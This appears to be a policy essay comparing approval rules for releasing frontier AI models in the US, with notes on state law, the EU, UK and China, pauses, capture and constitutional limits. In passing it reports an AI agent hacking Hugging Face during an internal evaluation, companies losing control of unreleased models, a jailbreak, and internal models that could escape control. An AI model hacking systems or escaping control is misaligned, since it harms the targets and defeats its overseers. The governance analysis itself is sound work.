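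Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their September draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

### What the companies proposed

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make testing by CAISI compulsory, but the test could not block a release, and the company could release its model once a deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the gate would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and capacity allowed. If five companies each released four models a year, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would come to $500,000 per release.

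A test with a deadline can still help, because the company would learn about problems before launch and officials would have evidence if they later wanted to use another power. But an overworked tester would have no way to ask for more time, and the plan would also override state laws, which would remove one of the other bodies that might object. The institute thinks much depends on the plan's promise of liability for severe harms, which OpenAI states only as a general principle. It also questions the plan's reliance on private assessors, because it thinks government staff could be faster and more independent with about five leading companies to check.

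Anthropic has called publicly for a law that lets the government block unsafe releases. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The draft does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's public call, because one bill can create a power and remove others, as the July FRONTIER text does. The limits a bill puts on existing powers therefore matter as much as the new power it grants.

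The table leaves out Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' bill, whose procedures are less clear.

| Plan | What has to happen before release | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' framework, 2024 | The developer gets a licence | The licensing body, or the President if it copies CFIUS |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer registers and publishes a report | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
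| FRONTIER Act, revised | No federal approval | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | The developer gets approval | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government staff test the model | Commerce Secretary |
| Kill-switch bill | The developer makes sure it can shut the model down | Homeland Security, in an emergency |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI tests the model or the deadline passes | Nobody, on the basis of the test |

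### Where other vetoes come in

A state could become a second gatekeeper, though none has yet given itself the power to approve models. The laws enacted in California, New York and Illinois concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Stricter versions have tended to fail. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the modest state measures that became law mirror what companies already do. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred releases posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the enacted law is closer to the other states' transparency rules.

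The July FRONTIER text would have stopped states from imposing new rules on developers about disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit category covers any requirement that a developer obtain a state's approval before release, so it would have ruled out state licences. As the Foundation for American Innovation describes it, states would generally have kept their authority over how people deploy and use AI. A plain ban on releasing dangerous models, enforced in court without any licence or audit, doesn't fit neatly into any of the three areas, so New York's original bill might have survived. State attorneys general could also have asked a court to enforce the federal transparency rules, for instance against a developer that released a model without the required report.

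Under the three later bills, states could go further. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a floor that leaves states free to adopt stronger protections. If several states then required their own approval, a national release would need all of them to agree. The developer could leave a strict state out of the release, as drug companies sometimes leave out a country on the European lead-country route. That would be easier than complying with Commerce's June letter, because a company can estimate its users' locations more easily than their nationalities. Losing a large state such as California would still be expensive, and several AI companies have their headquarters there.

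Export controls would add another veto but no new decision-maker, because Commerce's export bureau answers to the same Secretary who would hold the emergency power under most of the bills. A developer with a domestic licence could still lose its foreign customers, or all its customers, as happened in June. Giving the Secretary a second power does little to correct a bad judgement. It mainly lets the Secretary choose which procedure to use, a choice the July FRONTIER text was meant to limit.

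Government purchasing is a weaker gate because an agency that refuses to buy a model doesn't stop anyone else from using it. However, a developer that wants public contracts may change its product to get them. Under the July text, states could still have set their own rules for the AI systems they buy and use, so a state barred from licensing models could have required an audit of every model it bought.

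### Gates in the EU, the UK and China

Developers also have to consider foreign governments. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess the model's risks and reduce them, but it does not need approval before release. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The member states advise the Commission through a board, so it acts as a lead agency with consultation. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fines.

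A single country can still interrupt a service under other laws. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. No other European regulator had to agree. The order applied only in Italy, but each of the EU's national authorities has a similar power.

The UK has no approval step for frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers and cannot stop a release. China's system is much closer to a licence. Its rules, in force since August 2023, apply only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion, and in practice they register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads, although seven bodies issued the rules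 together. The assessment is largely about content, including politics, so registration is weak evidence about the risk of cyberattacks or loss of control.

### How a developer could look for the easiest gate

Where private auditors do the testing, a developer can choose a lenient one, much as medical device makers can in the EU and researchers can when they choose an independent ethics board. The July FRONTIER text has stronger safeguards than either system. Commerce would license an auditor only after approving its methods and finding it independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke the licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Auditors would also send their reports directly to the government, so a developer could not hide a bad report and hire another auditor.

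The developer could still pick an auditor whose approved methods suit its model, and the auditor would know that nothing in the text stops the developer from replacing it after a critical report. The auditor would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proved wilful misconduct, so its main reason to be strict would be the threat of losing its licence. It would be better for Commerce to assign auditors, or at least to require a developer to explain why it had replaced one.

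There is no licensing law, but the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most developers will probably choose auditors they already know, because they have little time and few firms are experienced.

A developer can also avoid a gate by publishing a model's weights, because the government's voluntary review does not cover open models. The July text treats a release of weights as a substantial change, so the developer would have to report on the risks, but Commerce would not have to approve the release. An emergency order issued afterwards could bind the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly working with them, but not strangers who had already downloaded the model. The licence in the 2024 framework could have prevented such a release by restricting a dangerous model to vetted customers.

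Launching abroad helps some developers more than others. The July text would still cover an American company that launched abroad, because it applies to foreign as well as interstate commerce. It would also cover a Chinese company that published its weights from China if the company did business with Americans, but fines of $10 million a day mean little to a firm with no American assets. Developers may more often skip a strict market. In 2024, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans lost access to the models but were not protected from anything users elsewhere might do with them.

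A rule that applies only at release would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, for example to write code or run experiments, though such a model could still escape control or help an employee carry out an attack. The EU's rules generally do not cover purely internal uses that don't affect outsiders. The July FRONTIER text covers internal use in its audits and emergency orders, and the SAFE AI draft requires testing before internal deployment. These provisions also protect the public if strict gates slow approval, since a company would then have more reason to keep its best models in-house, where fewer outsiders can find their flaws.

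Finally, a developer could build a model just below the law's computing threshold. The July text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Commerce could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing, and the Secretary would have no emergency power over any that stayed below the threshold.

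## Which rule suits which AI decision

Most of the AI bills before Congress would let the Commerce Secretary decide alone whether to stop a model. Records of how regulators reviewed medicines, dams and radio networks can help judge whether that is a good rule, but only where an AI review would resemble those reviews.

### How an AI review would differ

Agencies that review an AI model all depend on its developer for access. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups complained that companies are voluntarily open only as far as they choose to be, and that they had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. If three agencies receive the same incomplete file, all three can approve a dangerous model.

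The agencies may also run similar tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more computing time per question. If every agency tested with little computing time, all of them could miss the same ability. In the earlier arithmetic, sharing evidence half the time let thirteen times as many dangerous models past a joint veto. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, not from a government tester, so accepting outside evidence might improve a gate more than adding another agency would.

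Expertise is divided unevenly among the agencies. The NSA picks models for review under the June order by their cyber capabilities, so a model with ordinary hacking skills but dangerous biological knowledge could in principle escape it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wrote before Ball joined the Trump administration, think the government as a whole lacks technical expertise. If they are right, the widest gap in expertise is between the agencies and the companies, and changing the voting rule will not close it.

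Speed matters more for AI models than for drugs. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, contrasts AI companies, which release models every few months, with agencies such as the FDA, whose reviews can take years. A company that releases four models a year has 91 days between launches. A joint veto with parallel reviews, which took 55 days on average in the earlier calculation, would use up 60% of that time. According to press reports cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), cutting the government's early access from a planned 90 days to 30 was critical to reducing the industry's scepticism about the June order.

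Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers rather than individual models. Agencies could then settle some disagreements during a yearly examination of each company's procedures instead of at every launch. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, so yearly examinations would reduce disputes over releases without ending them.

Reviewers are scarce. Sexton puts the yearly budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre, at $15 million, while the Associated Press puts it at $10 million. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, so even $15 million comes to only $1.5 million to $3 million per company, while Sexton's target would provide $10 million to $20 million. Carpenter and Ezell note that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, though they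 had thousands of banks to examine. New laws may not fix the shortage, judging by the title of one LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

A shortage of testers also weakens the case for several reviewers. Three agencies with a third of the testers each might all test badly. If they pool their testers in one centre, the tests will be better, but the agencies will share whatever mistakes the centre makes. A sensible compromise is to pool the routine tests and have each agency run its own tests for the danger it knows best.

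### Hosted models and published weights

A company can withdraw a hosted model, which runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw published weights. This difference affects how much harm a false approval does, and therefore which approval rule is best.

Suppose a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as a false refusal if it stays available for a year, and the harm builds up evenly. If the model is hosted and the agencies have it withdrawn after 30 days, the ratio falls to about 8. When all the agencies look for the same danger, a joint veto beats majority approval only if the ratio is above 48, so the veto is better for published weights, which can't be recalled, and worse for the hosted model. When each agency can detect only its own kind of danger, the threshold falls to about 7, and the choice for the hosted model is close.

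Withdrawal works only if someone notices the danger. Amazon raised the alarm two days after Fable 5 came out, but less obvious misuse could go unnoticed for months. Withdrawal also can't erase what users have already learned, such as how to make a pathogen, or recover a stolen copy of the model.

A refusal to let a company publish a model's weights is much easier to reverse than an approval. An agency that refuses in March can change its mind in June, after more tests, but it can't undo an approval once the weights are out. Sexton thinks that decisions to block or release a model should be temporary and as reversible as possible. For weights, only a refusal can meet that standard, which is a reason to accept more false refusals.

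Some dangers arise before a model is released. In July an AI agent built from OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said publicly that this happened during an internal evaluation, Roll Call reports. Requiring regulators to approve releases could not have stopped it.

### Two agencies approve and the cyber agency objects

Suppose a company wants to offer a new hosted model. The biosecurity and nuclear agencies approve it, but the cyber agency objects because the model broke into several test networks.

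Under a joint veto, any one agency can keep a model off the market. This protects the public when only the cyber agency understands the danger, because the others can't outvote it. But it also lets the biosecurity agency block a model over a hacking test it doesn't understand, or delay the release by never replying. Deadlines would deal with the delays, but they wouldn't stop agencies with a single mission from overusing their vetoes.

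Under majority approval, the model would be released despite the cyber agency's objection. One mistaken or stubborn agency can't keep a useful product from the public, and the company gets its answer sooner. But the votes of the biosecurity and nuclear agencies are not evidence about the risk of hacking. Discussion before the vote, which brought the results of different rules much closer together in Goeree and Yariv's experiment, would help if the cyber agency could show the others its evidence. Some of that evidence may be classified, though, and officials without the technical background can't easily tell a strong warning from a weak one. Majority approval is better suited to questions that every member can judge, such as whether a company has followed its own safety plan.

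With a lead agency, the result depends on which agency leads. If Commerce leads, as it would under most of the bills, it may approve a model's release over the cyber agency's objection. One official then answers for the decision and can weigh benefits that a single-mission agency would ignore. But the lead may overrule a warning because it doesn't understand it or finds it inconvenient. Hydropower law offers a partial remedy by requiring FERC to publish findings when it departs from certain recommendations by other agencies. Deadlines also have to bind the lead, which they don't do in export licensing.

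If each agency could veto a release only over its own hazard, the power to block would belong to the agency that knows the subject. The cyber agency could stop the model, but it would have to explain in writing, before a deadline, what the model can do and what change would remove the objection. If the company or another agency disputed the reasons, the case would go to a panel that could overturn the veto. The European lead-country route for medicines is similar, with narrow grounds for objection and arbitration of disputes.

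But hazards overlap. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was a cyberattack and, arguably, a loss of control. Agencies would be tempted to define their hazards too broadly, much as European regulators used their narrow right of objection to haggle over product information. Congress could assign each hazard, including loss of control, to one agency and let the panel dismiss objections outside that agency's field.

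The panel also has to be able to tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose each agency sees only its own kind of danger and the dangers are divided equally among the three. The panel releases half of the safe models that agencies have vetoed and a tenth of the dangerous ones. The shares that reach the public are then

$$\text{safe: } 0.729+0.5\times0.271\approx 0.86 \qquad \text{dangerous: } 0.162+0.1\times0.838\approx 0.25$$

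On these numbers, the limited veto beats majority approval once a false approval is about 3.4 times as bad as a false refusal, and a joint veto overtakes it at about 31 times. If the panel released half of everything, 58% of dangerous models would get through, and one of the other two rules would always do better.

The table scores the four designs under the same assumptions. Scores labeled "models" are calculated from invented error rates and review times. Those labeled "data" come from measurements of the same rule in a laboratory or another industry, and those labeled "analogy" are inferred from a similar rule. None of the scores is based on data about AI reviews, because no country has run enough of them.

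| Design | False approvals (dangerous models released) | False refusals (safe models stopped) | Average delay | Forum shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint veto | 16% (models) | 27% (models; laboratory data agree that refusals are common) | 55 days (models) | Companies may skip the country (analogy) |
| Majority approval | 85% (models) | 3% (models) | 30 days (models) | Little scope at home (analogy) |
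| Lead agency with deadlines | 67% (models) | 10% (models) | 55 days (models) | High if the company can choose its lead (data) |
| Veto limited to own hazard, with a panel | 25% (models) | 14% (models) | 60 days (models) | Companies may argue that a softer agency owns the risk (analogy) |

The delay for the lead agency assumes a 30-day limit on advice. The 60-day figure for the limited veto assumes that the agencies finish their reviews before a 30-day appeal begins. Only about one in six of the safe models released would need an appeal. The lead agency's 67% could fall to 20% if it always deferred to the right specialist.

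For a new hosted model, the limited veto looks like the best choice, since a ratio of 8 lies between 3.4 and 31. For a release of model weights, with a ratio of 100, the panel lets too much through, so an agency's veto over its own hazard should probably be final until the company has new evidence. For small updates to an approved model, a lead agency with a short deadline should be enough, because most updates add little danger and three reviews of each would exhaust the reviewers. The order of these recommendations is more reliable than the thresholds, which would change with different error rates.

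### A short pause by one agency

A temporary hold can rest on weaker evidence than a refusal, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Suppose a two-week pause does a twentieth as much harm as a refusal, and the agencies use the time to find out whether the model is dangerous. Pausing when only one agency raises an alarm is then worthwhile if a false approval is at least about 2.4 times as bad as a false refusal, compared with 48 times for refusing outright.

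American law already gives one official, the Secretary of Transportation, the power to stop rocket launches. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition, suspension, and end of launches*, the Secretary can immediately stop a licensed launch that would harm public safety or national security, and the order stays in force during a review. A launch, like the publication of a model's weights, can't be undone, so the law allows the stop to come before the review.

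The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the July shutdown bill, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a similar power over large hosted models. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could block the order. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration while the order stayed in force, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

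The power would come too late for some dangers, because it requires an incident that has already happened outside structured testing, such as a loss of control or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people. The jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have either, because it began in a test.

The bill allows a more proportionate response, because Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version. Suspending only a model's hacking tools would disrupt its users far less than the shutdown in June did.

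A power to pause is easy to overuse. If three agencies each independently raise a false alarm about 10% of safe models, together they would pause 27% of them. With 20 frontier releases a year, 19 of them safe, that would mean about five needless pauses a year. Congress could limit each agency to one pause per model unless it finds new evidence, and require the agency to publish the general reason for a pause within days.

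Deciding who may extend a pause is harder. Suppose the cyber agency needs one other agency's vote to form a majority. If all three agencies look for the same danger, at least one of the other two would also object to 96% of dangerous models but only 19% of safe ones, so the vote would separate real alarms from false ones very well. If only the cyber agency can see the danger, at least one of the others would object to 19% of dangerous models and 19% of safe ones, so the vote would be useless. A majority should therefore decide only if the agencies can examine the evidence together. Otherwise, a lead agency should decide after hearing from outside experts with the necessary clearance, and give written reasons that a court can review.

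The agency that orders a pause should not be the one to extend it. The Energy Department's extensions of emergency orders for power plants show how contentious renewals can be. Grid operators generally supported the department's interventions, according to Power Magazine, but Michigan's attorney general asked a court in July 2025 to review one order as "arbitrary and illegal". The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary both issue a suspension and renew it every 90 days. A company would take a serious risk by ignoring an order it was contesting, since a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk.

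### Capture and political pressure

Critics of a single decider worry that a company or a President needs to win over only one person. Sexton argues that giving the executive branch direct authority over releases invites White House interference, and notes that the government acted against Fable 5 but not against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable. Administration officials disagreed that other models were as dangerous. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, three months after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but doesn't claim that the order was retaliation.

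Giving several agencies a veto has the opposite weakness, because each veto gives a rival or a politician another agency to pressure. Suppose each agency gives way to pressure 10% of the time, independently of the others, and otherwise decides correctly.

| Rule | Pressure blocks a safe model | Pressure releases a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
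| Joint veto of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |

A joint veto makes it very hard to corrupt the process into approving a dangerous model, but easy to corrupt it into blocking a safe one. Majority approval resists pressure in both directions. These advantages disappear if the pressure comes from someone all three agencies obey. Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security all answer to the President, so an order from the White House could change all three votes at once. Written reasons, published results and access to a court matter more against that kind of pressure than the rules on who votes.

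Some would move the judgement out of government. Sexton thinks private auditors could be insulated from the White House, but might become rubber stamps because AI companies pay them. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO, Congress's investigative arm, report every year on whether the auditors are still independent of the industry, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). These reports might expose a pattern of leniency, but only after the auditors had approved the models.

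Voluntary arrangements can also be captured by industry. Just Security warns that a system that relies on officials' discretion can turn into patronage, giving favoured companies a say over who gets early access to powerful models. Smaller rivals would then face rules that their largest competitors had helped to write.

Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with safeguards against capture. To answer the objection that industry or politicians would take it over, Rasser points to June, when there was no established process and one company's unverified claims led to a worldwide shutdown of another's product. This is a good argument for having a process, but it leaves open how many agencies should take part.

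### Legal limits on licensing

Only Congress could create most of these designs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that requiring approval before release would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency power of such importance. Just Security's analysis of the June order agrees that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit without a statute behind it. The export order against Anthropic did cite a statute, but Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

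The First Amendment, which protects free speech, sets another limit. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that people write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect protection for text that people use a model to produce. If a court treated a release licence as a restraint on speech, the licence would need four safeguards:

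- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A joint veto that lets an agency block a model by not responding would do badly on this test. The current framework could not provide clear public standards if Congress made it compulsory, because it is unpublished. A veto tied to a named hazard, with written reasons, a deadline and an appeal that can end in court, comes closest to meeting all four requirements.

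The same requirements make it risky to count an agency's silence as a refusal, because the government would be stopping a release without justifying its decision. Counting silence as consent would be easier to defend in court but would allow the release of a larger number of dangerous models. Congress could ease this tradeoff by allowing an agency one short extension if it names the test it still has to run.

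The level of scrutiny depends on what the agencies test for. A rule aimed at particular content, such as instructions for a biological weapon, would have to be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest, while a rule that doesn't single out content would face an easier test. Mark and Scher find support for rules on biological risks in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that they planned an imminent attack. They are less sure about loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. Both work at organisations concerned with AI safety, and no court has tested their predictions. If they are right, a refusal would be hardest to defend when it is based on loss of control, a danger that no federal agency is clearly responsible for.
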